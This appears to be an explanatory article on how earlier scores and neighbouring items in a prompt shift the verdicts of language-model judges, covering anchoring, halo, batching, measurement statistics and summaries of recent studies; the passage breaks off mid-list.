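# How earlier scores in a prompt affect the later scores of a language-model judge

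## Several scores in one context, and how to measure their influence on each other

A language-model judge is a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, used to score or classify a text against stated criteria. The text may be a student's essay, a forum comment, a summary of a news article or, very often, the output of another language model. Developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most older automatic measures need a reference answer, which many tasks do not have. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the judge formally as a function that takes one or more texts and an evaluation context and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference or a written rationale.

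In the simplest case, the judge gives one score to one text. With a prompt template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, the judge reads a question and a response and gives a single whole number from 1 to 10 that covers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity together. Users often want more from a request. They may want a separate score for each quality, verdicts on fifty comments at once, or a verdict on the next comment in a queue that is being judged in one long conversation. In all of these cases, the judge produces a score with other scores already in its context, and those scores can change the new one, usually moving it closer to them but sometimes further away.

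Here, an item is one text to judge. An attribute is one quality scored on a scale, such as fluency, and a rubric criterion is one requirement in a checklist. A verdict is the number or category the judge gives.

### Why users put several judgments in one call

The main reason to score several items in one request is to save money. Providers bill by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and every request has to repeat the instructions. Suppose a moderation policy is 1,000 tokens long and a typical comment is 50. Sending twenty-five comments separately takes 26,250 input tokens, while sending them together with one copy of the policy takes 2,250. Anthropic's customer guide *Content moderation* recommends such batches for moderation that doesn't have to happen in real time, but adds that larger batches may slightly lower quality.

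When one prompt asks for scores on several attributes, the text also has to be included only once. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) note that separate requests can become infeasible for tasks with many labels and long texts. They also mention a second argument for joint scoring, that the score for one attribute may help the model judge another.

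Earlier scores also end up in prompts for reasons other than saving money. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which a judge rejects a draft and the revised draft comes back with the old score still attached.

### The three settings

The first setting is several attributes of one text. An invented prompt:

```
Rate the answer from 1 to 10, first for style and then for accuracy.

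Question: Why is the sky blue?
Answer: Sunlight arrives white and leaves a trail of blue behind it.
Air scatters blue waves most, because they are the longest of all.

Reply in this form:  style: _  accuracy: _
```

The answer is well written but only half right. Air does scatter blue light more than red, but the answer gives the wrong reason. The real reason is that blue light has shorter waves. A checklist works in much the same way, except that the judge gives a yes or no for each rubric criterion instead of a number for each attribute. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judging one criterion at a time with judging the whole rubric and returning all the verdicts together.

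The second setting is a batch of items:

```
For each comment, decide "keep" or "remove".

c1: Great save in the last minute!
c2: That referee should lose his licence.
c3: You people are too stupid to watch football.

Reply in this form:  {"c1": _, "c2": _, "c3": _}
```

In the third setting the earlier verdicts are already history when the new item arrives:

```
You moderate a football forum. Decisions so far today:
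comment 311: remove
comment 312: remove
comment 313: keep
comment 314: remove

New comment 315: The referee needs new glasses and a new job.
Decide "keep" or "remove".
```

Logs like this vary in length. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) examines conversations that place up to fifty old items before the new one, each in full and with its yes-or-no judgment. At the other extreme, the log is a single line attached to a revised draft, such as "prior score: 2.6".

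All of these are shared contexts, meaning prompts or conversations that already contain other items or verdicts when the judge gives its verdict. The alternative is separate calls, where each item or criterion gets its own request, with no other item, criterion or earlier verdict in it.

### Why a later verdict can depend on an earlier one

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. When the model reaches the verdict on c3 in the batch above, the text so far includes the instructions, all three comments, and its own verdicts on c1 and c2.

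Write x for the three comments together and y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the verdicts. The probability of the whole answer is then a product of three factors, where the vertical bar means "given":

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

With more items, the product has one factor for each verdict, conditioned on all the texts and all the verdicts before it. This is only the chain rule of probability, so it would hold for a perfectly fair judge too. But a fair judge's factor for c3 would depend only on the text of c3. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call a grader separable if every item gets the same verdict regardless of what else is in the prompt and where the item appears. They point out that nothing in the design of these models enforces separability.

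Xie and Alanwar use the factorisation to define two routes by which a batch can affect a verdict. The text channel is influence through the other items' texts, and the verdict channel is influence through the verdicts already in the context. Only the text channel can affect the verdict on c1, since no verdict precedes it, while both channels can affect the verdict on c3.

When one text gets several attribute scores, there are no other texts, so only the verdict channel remains, though merely mentioning other attributes in the instructions might have some effect. The bare log of decisions also has only a verdict channel, while a conversation that keeps the old comments has both channels. This matters in practice because hiding the earlier scores from the judge would close the verdict channel but leave the other open.

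### Anchoring, contrast, halo and true correlation

The usual direction of the effect is called anchoring, a term from psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

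For a judge, anchoring is the movement of a later score toward an earlier one in its context. The term describes only the change in scores and does not imply that a language model goes through the same mental steps as a person. Contrast is movement away from the earlier score, as when a passable essay gets a lower mark after three brilliant ones than it would get alone. Both effects can in principle occur in the same context. Three high marks might pull the fourth mark up through the verdict channel while the three excellent texts push it down through the text channel. The average effect over many cases could then be near zero even if both effects were substantial.

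Halo is any correlation between attribute scores beyond what the qualities themselves justify. It can arise because the judge anchors on scores it gave earlier in the same output, or because a general impression of the text affects every score. For example, a judge that favours long answers may raise its scores for style, accuracy and helpfulness alike, even when it gives each score in a separate call and has no earlier score to anchor on.

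Scores can also be correlated because the qualities they measure are correlated. People who write clean sentences also tend to order their paragraphs well, so accurate scores for fluency and coherence rise and fall together even when neither score influences the other. Researchers who study human raters have long had difficulty telling this true correlation apart from halo. *Nature and consequences of halo error*, a review of that research, suggests a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, partly because true and illusory halo remain confounded.

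### A worked example

Suppose the answer about the sky gets 9 for style and 4 for accuracy in separate calls, for a total of 13, and that it deserves these scores. Suppose also that in a shared context, the second score is 0.7 times the value it would have alone plus 0.3 times the score before it. This rule is made up, and real judges may not follow one this simple, but it is about the simplest form that anchoring could take.

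If the judge scores style first, style gets 9 and accuracy gets 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. If the judge scores accuracy first, accuracy gets 4 and style gets 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5.

| Procedure | Style | Accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Style first | 9 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| Accuracy first | 7.5 | 4 | 11.5 |

The two orders give totals three points apart for the same text and the same judge. Averaging over both orders happens to restore the total of 13, but not the individual scores. Style averages 8.25 and accuracy 4.75, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.5.

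Over many texts the same rule creates a correlation out of nothing. Let A and B be two attributes with no correlation and the same variance σ². The judge reports A first and then 0.7B + 0.3A. The covariance of the two reported scores is 0.3σ², because B contributes nothing to it. The variance of the second reported score is (0.7² + 0.3²)σ² = 0.58σ². A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives

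0.3σ² / (σ × √0.58 σ) = 0.3 / 0.762 ≈ 0.39

From the scores alone, a researcher could not tell this judge from a fair one that rates two attributes with a true correlation of 0.39. If the attributes are positively correlated, the mixture raises the correlation further, for example from 0.5 to about 0.73. Contrast lowers the correlation. If the judge took the second score it would otherwise give and subtracted 0.3 times the amount by which the first score exceeds the average, two independent attributes would show a correlation of about −0.29.

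### Four statistics

The mean shift is the average score in one condition minus the average in another. If a set of essays averages 7.0 in separate calls and 6.6 in a shared context, the mean shift is −0.4. Its advantage is that it is in the units of the scale, but changes in opposite directions cancel. If half of the essays gain a point and half lose one, the mean shift is zero.

Whether 0.4 is a lot depends on how much the scores vary anyway. Cohen's d expresses the mean shift in units of that variation. In the form that Kapetanovic and colleagues use,

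d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores with the earlier score present, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same quantities without it. A shift of −0.4 on scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives d = −0.5. On scores with a standard deviation of 2 the same shift gives only −0.2. So d is hard to compare across studies, since repeated scores of a few similar texts vary little and make a given shift look large.

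The flip rate is the share of decisions that differ between two conditions for the same items. If 14 of 100 comments switch between "keep" and "remove" when the batch changes, the flip rate is 14 percent. It complements the mean shift well because opposite changes do not cancel. However, it depends on how many items lie near the dividing line. If items are accepted at a score of 4 or higher, a move from 3.9 to 4.1 counts as a flip, but a larger move from 1 to 3 does not.

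Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of texts that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank three texts A, B, C and the judge ranks them A, C, B, two pairs agree and one does not, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 ≈ 0.33. Researchers mostly use tau to compare a judge with human experts. Because tau depends only on ranks, it does not change if an influence lowers every score by one point.

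### What each design can establish

The easiest evidence to collect is a correlation. A researcher asks the judge to score several attributes in one answer, then compares how strongly those scores correlate across texts with how strongly human scores of the same texts do. Stureborg and colleagues do this with summaries of news articles, and also look at the distribution of one attribute's score given the score before it. If the judge's scores correlate far more strongly than the human scores, anchoring may be the cause, but a general impression of the text would have the same result.

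The human figure isn't the true one either, because human raters show halo too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tries to remove the legitimate part of the correlation with a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. Halo is then the average correlation among the prediction errors. Sunkavalli warns that the result depends heavily on which raters and essays go into the model. A cleaner solution is to build test material with a controlled true correlation. The experiment in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* did this with human raters, who watched sets of videotapes that differed widely in how strongly the rated qualities were correlated.

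Changing the order of the attributes shows whether an attribute's place has a causal effect on its score. The text, the judge and the list of attributes stay the same, so any systematic difference in the score must come from the change of place. In the worked example, the accuracy score rises from 4 to 5.5. Stureborg and colleagues move coherence from first place to fourth and compute Kendall's tau between its scores and expert scores at each place. The earlier scores are the likely cause of a place effect, but an attribute in fourth place is also further from the text and follows a longer answer. In a batch, a new order also rearranges the neighbours' texts, so their effect can't be separated from that of the neighbours' scores.

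A more direct method is to insert a random earlier score into the prompt. Earlier scores are normally informative: a draft that got 2 out of 5 was probably weak, and its revision may well be weak too, so a judge that takes the 2 into account is not obviously wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues instead draw a prior score at random between 0 and 3.99 on a five-point scale and attach it to an answer that never changes. Because this score is unrelated to the answer's quality, a judge that scores the answer on its merits should give the same scores on average with and without it.

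The text around the number also needs a control. A line that reads "prior score" implies that the text is a revision, which might lower the score by itself. The same researchers therefore run a condition that mentions the revision but gives no score. This does not completely isolate the number's effect, because the version with the score also states which attempt it is. Every planted score is below the acceptance mark of 4, so a lower average could mean either that new scores move toward the planted score or that the judge is harsher on any text that was previously rejected. To separate the two, a researcher can check whether higher planted scores lead to higher new ones. Under the 0.7/0.3 rule, raising the planted score by one point would raise the new score by 0.3 points.

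Experimenters can also plant a whole history. Temkit puts the same item after a run of answers that are 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes", or evenly split, and compares each case with a clean conversation. The histories consist of clearly good and clearly bad items, so a run of mostly "no" answers is also a run of mostly bad texts. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole history and cannot separate the effect of the answers from that of the texts.

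Separating the channels requires changing the answer while the model is writing it. Xie and Alanwar stop a batch answer just before the verdict on a chosen item. They replace the verdicts written so far with verdicts from a different batch, leave all the texts unchanged, and record the next-token probabilities. Any change in these probabilities must then come through the verdict channel. Swapping the neighbours' texts while keeping the verdicts isolates the text channel. The method requires access to the model's next-token probabilities and control over the text it continues from. It also produces combinations that the model is unlikely to write, such as a row of harsh verdicts on harmless comments, and this mismatch may itself affect the next verdict.

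The last comparison, and the one that matters most to users, is between a text's score in a shared context and its score in a separate call. The difference measures the combined effect of the other texts, the earlier scores, position and changes in wording, but it doesn't show which of these is responsible. Deciding which score is better requires human labels or some other standard, because a judge can also be wrong about a text it scores alone.

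### Why every comparison needs a noise baseline

A judge may give two different answers to the same prompt. The software usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, but small rounding differences in the computation can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. Some verdicts will therefore differ between runs even when the earlier scores stay the same, and a researcher who attributes every difference to the earlier scores will overestimate their influence.

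The simplest remedy is to send the same prompt twice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the "excess", which is the share of verdicts that change under a manipulation minus the share that change when the same prompt is repeated. If 12 of 100 verdicts change when an earlier score appears in the prompt, and 5 of 100 change when the identical prompt is repeated, the excess is 7 percentage points. The excess can slightly understate the real effect, because a chance change sometimes reverses one caused by the manipulation.

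Repeating a prompt shows how much a judge's scores vary by chance, but not how much they vary with trivial changes to the prompt. Moving an item into a batch changes its label and the wording of the instructions, and some judges react to those changes alone. Xie and Alanwar therefore rename the labels within a batch, reword the instruction, and run the same prompts one at a time, then compare the effect of a new batch with the largest of these baselines. In an order experiment, the baseline comes from running the same order twice. For a planted score, it comes from a line of similar length that gives the judge nothing to anchor on. Lukassen and colleagues include a neutral note like this to measure the effect of adding any note. For an edit in the middle of an answer, the baseline comes from putting the same answer through the same procedure without the edit.

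Kapetanovic and colleagues make 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature, so their average for each text is quite precise. But they have only 20 texts, and more calls would not show how the effect varies across other texts, so they compute their intervals by resampling the texts rather than the calls.

Correlations are a special case because noise lowers them. If two runs of the same judge correlate at 0.8 for each attribute, and the noise in the two attributes is independent, a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying scores will be measured as 0.4. A noisy judge can therefore appear to have less halo than a consistent one, and scoring each attribute in a separate call can appear to reduce halo when it is partly adding noise.

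The choice of texts can also bias the measurement. Suppose a team takes the highest-scoring essays from a batch and has the judge score them again one by one. Their scores will fall on average even if the batch had no influence, because some of them scored high by luck. To avoid this, the team has to choose the essays before it sees any scores, or rescore the whole batch.

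## Rating several attributes of one text in a single call

In 2024, Stureborg and colleagues published the first study that looked directly for anchoring between attribute scores. Their judges were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, which are now several generations old. The texts came from SummEval, a public collection of 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Human experts had already scored every summary on coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts agree with the article), fluency (the quality of the individual sentences), and relevance (whether the summary picks out the important content).

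### Two experiments on news summaries

In the first experiment, GPT-4 received an article and a summary and generated all four scores, each from 1 to 10, in one output, always in the order above. Summaries that had just received a high coherence score got far higher consistency scores than those that had received a low one. Coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979 for GPT-4, against 0.315 for the human experts. Stureborg and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relies too heavily on the scores it has already written.

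The comparison omits the most important figure, the correlation between GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores when it gives each in a separate call. If that correlation was already above 0.9, scoring both in one output added little. The human correlation is a poor substitute because the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 out of 5 for consistency, and when scores vary so little, small disagreements can easily hide a real connection with another score. GPT-4 often gave low marks for factual consistency and never gave exactly 5 out of 10. A general impression of each summary could split the scores into high and low in this way and also produce a very high correlation.

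It is also unclear whether the 0.979 is a correlation between individual scores or averages. The figure caption doesn't specify this or give the number of summaries, and the appendix on anchoring contains only plots for the pairs of attributes. The difference matters because averaging hides variation in the scores and can raise the correlation. If the consistency scores at each level of coherence vary widely but their average climbs steadily from level to level, the individual scores might correlate with coherence at 0.5 while the averages correlate with it at nearly 1. The low human figure makes averaging a less likely explanation for the 0.979, provided the researchers calculated both numbers in the same way.

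In the second experiment, the researchers moved coherence from first place through to fourth, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Place of coherence in the output | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with experts | 0.400 | 0.391 | 0.359 | 0.368 |

Agreement is lower in the later places, but the largest drop is 0.041, and agreement is slightly higher in fourth place than in third. The paper gives no confidence intervals. If each tau was computed over all 1,600 summaries together, its standard error is very roughly 0.017, so the decline is small but not obviously noise. The differences between the four values are more precise than this standard error suggests, because all four use the same summaries and expert scores. But the sixteen summaries of each article are not independent observations, which reduces the precision.

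Other changes to the prompt mattered more. Switching GPT-4 from a five-point to a ten-point scale raised its tau for coherence from 0.332 to 0.450. Removing the article from GPT-3.5's prompt lowered its tau for coherence from 0.346 to 0.291. Even 0.346 is below all four values in the order experiment, although the two experiments may have used different settings.

The paper also compares GPT-4's scores from a prompt for one attribute with its scores from the joint prompt. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Averaged over the four attributes, alpha was 0.513 between the two prompts and 0.587 between repeated runs. If the sampling settings were the same, switching to the joint prompt changed the scores only a little more than rerunning the same prompt did. The average may understate the effect of earlier scores somewhat, because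 coherence came first in the joint output and had no earlier score to influence it. Even so, earlier scores probably did not dominate the later ones, since that would likely have produced a larger difference.

Stureborg and colleagues recommend asking for one attribute per output. They tested this advice together with their other guidelines on a second collection of summaries. But that collection covers only one attribute, how many of the article's facts a summary captures, so the test couldn't show whether separating attributes helps.

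### How much anchoring would 0.979 require?

The mixing rule from the worked example gives a sense of scale. Let w be the weight on the earlier score and ρ the correlation that the two attributes would have in separate calls. If both attributes vary equally, the correlation in the shared output is

r = (w + (1 − w)ρ) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ)

If ρ = 0.315, as in the human ratings, the coherence score would need a weight of about 0.81 in the consistency score to produce r = 0.979. A well-written summary with a serious factual error that deserves 9 for coherence and 2 for consistency would then get 0.19 × 2 + 0.81 × 9 = 7.67 for consistency.

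A weight that large should also have shown up in the order experiment. With coherence in second place, most of its score would come from the attribute before it. If that attribute were related to the experts' coherence scores only through its correlation of 0.315 with the judge's own coherence score, moving coherence from first place to second would halve its correlation with the experts' scores. In the experiment, tau fell by about 2 percent in second place, which a weight of about 0.2 would be enough to produce, and by 10 percent at worst. Tau and correlation are different measures, and the experiments used different models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this doesn't refute the first experiment. But the two results suggest effects of very different sizes.

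It is more plausible that GPT-4's separate scores would already have correlated well above 0.315, because something other than the earlier score was raising the correlation. This lowers the required weight only gradually, to about 0.68 if the separate scores correlate at 0.8 and about 0.54 if they correlate at 0.9. So if the 0.979 does describe individual scores and the rule is roughly right, GPT-4 probably anchored a good deal as well.

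### Newer judges beside human raters

Sunkavalli's essay-scoring audit, released in August 2026, is much broader. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on five competencies. Each time, it returned all five scores in one short output without explanations, so only a few characters of formatting separated the scores. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the scores.

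The average correlation between a judge's scores for two competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across judges. For the human reference scores on the same essays, it was 0.64. Some judges therefore separated the competencies more than the human scores did and others less, but no judge's average was close to 0.979.

Sunkavalli's main statistic is residual halo, the average correlation left after a statistical model removes the legitimate part. It was positive for all twelve judges, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 with a mean of 0.264. It was lower in the newer of two generations of Meta's Llama (0.16, down from 0.38) but higher in the newer of two versions of Amazon's Nova Lite (0.49, up from 0.25).

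Anchoring explains only part of this correlation. The statistical model assigns each essay one level of quality that applies to every rater. If a judge likes an essay more than the other raters do, all five of the judge's scores will be higher than the model predicts. Those errors will correlate even if the judge considered each competency independently.

The pre-registered comparison with humans used two trained raters per essay from ASAP, an older collection of English school essays. The raters' pooled residual halo was 0.148, and the judges' mean was 0.116 higher, just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays, while the humans had scored English essays on a different rubric. Sunkavalli therefore had the judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and fitted one model to the human and judge scores together.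 This check covers eleven judges because the provider had withdrawn the twelfth.

| Essay set | Residual halo, judges | Median, judges | Residual halo, two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| ASAP set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and most showed considerably less than both. The same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores. Because the statistic depends so much on which other raters are included, it is of little use for comparing studies. Sunkavalli ran the second check only after seeing the first result, without pre-registering it, and regards the question as unresolved. Still, the audit gives no good reason to think that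 current judges have more halo than trained people.

### Correlations from 0.99 down to zero

Four other studies happen to report how strongly a judge's sub-scores correlate. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) analysed the marks that three commercial models gave to 3,041 university students' answers in computer science. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate 4,210 remarks surgeons made to trainees during operations. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further on examples) to review feedback on student assignments. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) had five models rate 86 business reports.

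| Study | Attributes compared | All scores in one call? | Correlation between attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 3 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.99 |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 6 | Yes | 0.26 on average, ignoring sign; 0.63 at most |
| Qian and colleagues | 16 | Yes | Near zero for most pairs |
| Agachan and colleagues | 6 | No, one prompt per attribute | −0.16 to 0.21 |

The last study can't show whether earlier scores anchor later ones, because no judge could see an earlier score. It also isn't strong evidence against a general impression of each report influencing its scores. Almost every report got close to full marks on some attributes, and scores that are nearly all close to the maximum can't vary together much.

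Zhao and colleagues report the correlations closest to GPT-4's 0.979. Each model returned three sub-scores, for key concepts, reasoning and terminology, in one structured output. For the Qwen model, the reasoning and terminology scores predict about 98 percent of the variation in the key concepts score. The sub-scores overlap so much that using them together to predict the instructors' grades produces nonsensical results. For DeepSeek, a higher terminology score appears to lower the grade, although the terminology score on its own clearly rises with the grade.

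It is harder to establish whether the overlap is excessive, because the instructors gave only one overall grade, which leaves no human sub-scores for comparison, and there is no run with separate calls. The answers average about 540 characters, and a student who leaves out a key concept in a text that short has usually left out part of the reasoning too.

The differences in overlap between attributes are evidence against anchoring as the main cause. Key concepts and reasoning overlap most, while terminology is the most independent of the three for every model. If the output followed the order in which the paper lists the attributes, terminology came last and had the most earlier scores to anchor on. Similarity in meaning explains this pattern better than position does.

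The surgical study is the clearest counterexample. GPT-4o read the definitions of all six criteria, among them encouragement, urgency and clarity, and returned six scores in one list. The scores were only weakly correlated, and the strongest of the fifteen pairs, urgency and actionability, reached 0.63. Noise does not explain this, because when the researchers repeated the ratings, agreement on each criterion was between 0.92 and 1.00 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. Under the mixing rule, a weight of 0.81 would produce a correlation of at least 0.97 between neighbouring scores, whatever the correlation in separate calls. So GPT-4o must have anchored much less strongly on this task than the human baseline would imply for GPT-4 on the news summaries.

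The design favoured low correlations, though. Before the final scoring, Kocielnik and colleagues had GPT-4o score the remarks on a larger set of candidate criteria, then merged those whose scores rose and fell together, leaving six. The remarks are also short, about eight words on average, and many do only one thing. For example, "So what does that tell you?" invites reflection but has no urgency. The prompt also described, with examples, what different scores on each criterion look like, which gives a judge more definite guidance than a bare word like "coherence".

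In the study by Qian and colleagues, the human reviewers' labels correlated positively for many pairs of attributes, while the model's mostly did not. The researchers take this as a sign that people judge feedback as a whole and the model works through the rubric mechanically. That may be right, but the humans labelled 200 pieces of feedback and the model labelled a different set of 2,000. The model's content marks also averaged between 91 and 99 out of 100 for every system whose feedback it reviewed, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even if the model did judge the attributes separately, its labels were not necessarily accurate. Its agreement with the human labels on the content attributes was only 0.315 on Cohen's kappa.

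Correlations between scores from a single call therefore range from near 0 to near 1. The low values would be very hard to explain if every judge anchored heavily whenever it wrote several scores in a row. The choice of attributes, the range of quality among the texts and the definitions in the prompt all seem to affect the correlations strongly.

### Judges that confuse the criteria

The oldest rival explanation is the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of individual attributes. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who described it in 1920, and sets out a test in which the prompt contains no earlier score to anchor on. A model rates one attribute of an asset, and some versions of the prompt also include a favourable or unfavourable description of an unrelated attribute. If the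 rating shifts with that description, the model shows a halo effect.

Alternatively, the judge may not keep the criteria apart in the first place. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives halo-like effects as a reason to judge criteria one at a time, and cites two papers on the subject besides Stureborg and colleagues. Hu and colleagues (2024) address judges that confuse criteria. Such a judge might lower a summary's coherence score because of a factual error, or its relevance score because of clumsy grammar. Feuer and colleagues (2025) address criteria that collapse into a single factor, so that scores with different names mostly measure the same thing.

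In the simplest single-factor model, each score combines one general judgment with a part specific to the attribute. If the general judgment correlates at λ₁ with the first score and at λ₂ with the second, and the specific parts are independent, the two scores correlate at λ₁ × λ₂. Two scores that each correlate at 0.9 with the general judgment will therefore correlate at 0.81 with each other, even if the judge gives them in separate calls. For the two scores to correlate at 0.979, each would need to correlate at about 0.99 with the general judgment.

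If anchoring links the scores, an attribute's score should depend on the scores before it, and the effect should disappear when the attribute is scored first or alone. If a single common factor drives all the scores, order should make no difference, and scoring each attribute in a separate call should barely reduce the correlation between them. The small order effect for GPT-3.5 fits a large common factor with a modest amount of anchoring. However, the order experiment alone can't exclude stronger anchoring, because if the attributes already share most of their content, letting one score influence another would barely reduce agreement with the experts.

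Some of the best evidence that judges confuse criteria comes from experiments that Stureborg and colleagues ran for other purposes. Relevance means picking the right content from the article, so nobody can judge it without the article. Yet when the researchers removed the article, GPT-3.5's relevance scores still agreed with the experts' at a tau of 0.183, compared with 0.330 with the article. The judge must have been scoring some other feature of the summaries that tends to accompany relevance. Agreement on fluency also fell without the article, from 0.237 to 0.212, although fluency concerns only the summary's sentences and judging it should not require the article.

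They also found a common influence on the scores for all four attributes. GPT-4 gave its top scores to summaries with low perplexity, which means that a language model can predict their text easily. Summaries it rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.34, and those it rated 2 had 8.15. The corresponding averages for the human experts were much closer, at 6.36 and 6.80. GPT-4's top-rated summaries for consistency, fluency and relevance also had lower perplexity than its lowest-rated ones. A judge that favors predictable text will raise or lower all of a summary's scores together, even if earlier scores have no effect on later ones.

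*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar pattern, which it calls "criteria entanglement bias". Judges give similar scores across dimensions even when the text is objectively weaker on some of them. The bias was strong in creative writing and weaker in role-playing tasks, which the paper attributes to the role-playing evaluation treating its dimensions independently. That would fit anchoring, but the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the evaluation procedure.

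In the essay audit, when Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call, their median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The remaining 0.16 cannot come from anchoring, because those prompts contained no earlier scores.

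## Grading many items in one prompt: how many decisions change

In a batch, both the earlier verdicts and the texts of the other items can influence a verdict. Most studies of batches, however, measure only whether accuracy falls, and it usually falls little, if at all, in batches of moderate size.

### Batch prompting and its accuracy

In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) proposed putting several questions in one prompt to save money. Prompts at the time often had a dozen worked examples followed by one new question, so the model reread the examples for every question. Cheng and colleagues instead placed several numbered questions after the examples and had the model return numbered answers. If all questions are about equally long, one new question makes up a thirteenth of a prompt with twelve examples, while six make up a third. With six questions per prompt, the cost per question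 fell by up to a factor of five.

Batching questions raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on four of ten test sets and lowered it on six. The changes ranged from −4.0 to +3.0 points with the best batch size for each test set. The fivefold saving requires six questions per prompt, and at that size accuracy dropped sharply on four of the five test sets where the researchers compared batch sizes.

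Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested newer models on work closer to judging. Eight models in commercial use classified 3,962 tweets about content moderation, for instance by topic and relevance, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Trained assistants had already coded the tweets. In batches of up to 100, six of the eight models lost less than 2 points of accuracy, and the token cost fell by more than 80 percent. In batches of 250 or more, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points and often returned answers the software could not read. Several models sorted tweets by topic more accurately in larger batches, perhaps because seeing other tweets made the boundaries between categories clearer.

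*Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) also gives weak evidence in favour of batches. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with five batch sizes per configuration, and one text per prompt was not the most accurate size in more than half of the configurations. If batch size made no difference, that would be true of about four-fifths of them. Batching fails for some combinations of model and task. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), Gemma 4 26B gave unusable output for 72 percent of the items on one task when each prompt held ten, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68 percent on another.

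Pipal and colleagues argue that the error from moderate batches is smaller than the disagreement between human coders, which ranges from 6 to 21 percent. These figures are not directly comparable, because a loss of 2 points is a net change, in which new corrections offset new mistakes, while the human figure counts every disagreement. The comparable number for batches is the flip rate, which the study does not report.

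### Equal accuracy with different decisions

Suppose a judge decides on 100 comments twice, with the comments in different batches each time, and human moderators have labelled all of them.

| | Right the second time | Wrong the second time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right the first time | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Wrong the first time | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge is 80 percent accurate both times, yet 14 comments get different decisions. In general, the flip rate is the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of items that the judge gets wrong both times, which here is 20 + 20 − 2 × 13 = 14 percent. With the same accuracy, the flip rate could range from 0 percent, if the judge gets the same items wrong both times, to 40 percent, if it gets no item wrong twice.

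A researcher who only wants to know what share of a million tweets is hostile can often tolerate these changed decisions, but they matter much more to someone whose harmless comment a platform removes because of the other comments in the queue.

### An experiment with random batches

Xie and Alanwar give an example from a collection of school science answers. Asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, one student wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and the human grade was "correct". Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, also grades the answer correct when it grades it alone, with a probability of 0.97. In a random batch of 25 answers, it grades the same answer partially correct, with a probability that rounds to 1.00. Relabeling the items or rewording the instruction doesn't change that verdict. In a second random batch the grade is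 again partially correct, but in a third it is correct, with a probability of 1.00.

To find out how common this is, Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks:

- For harm, judges rated social-media comments on a five-level scale. The decision was whether a comment reached the level of insults or harassment aimed at a person.
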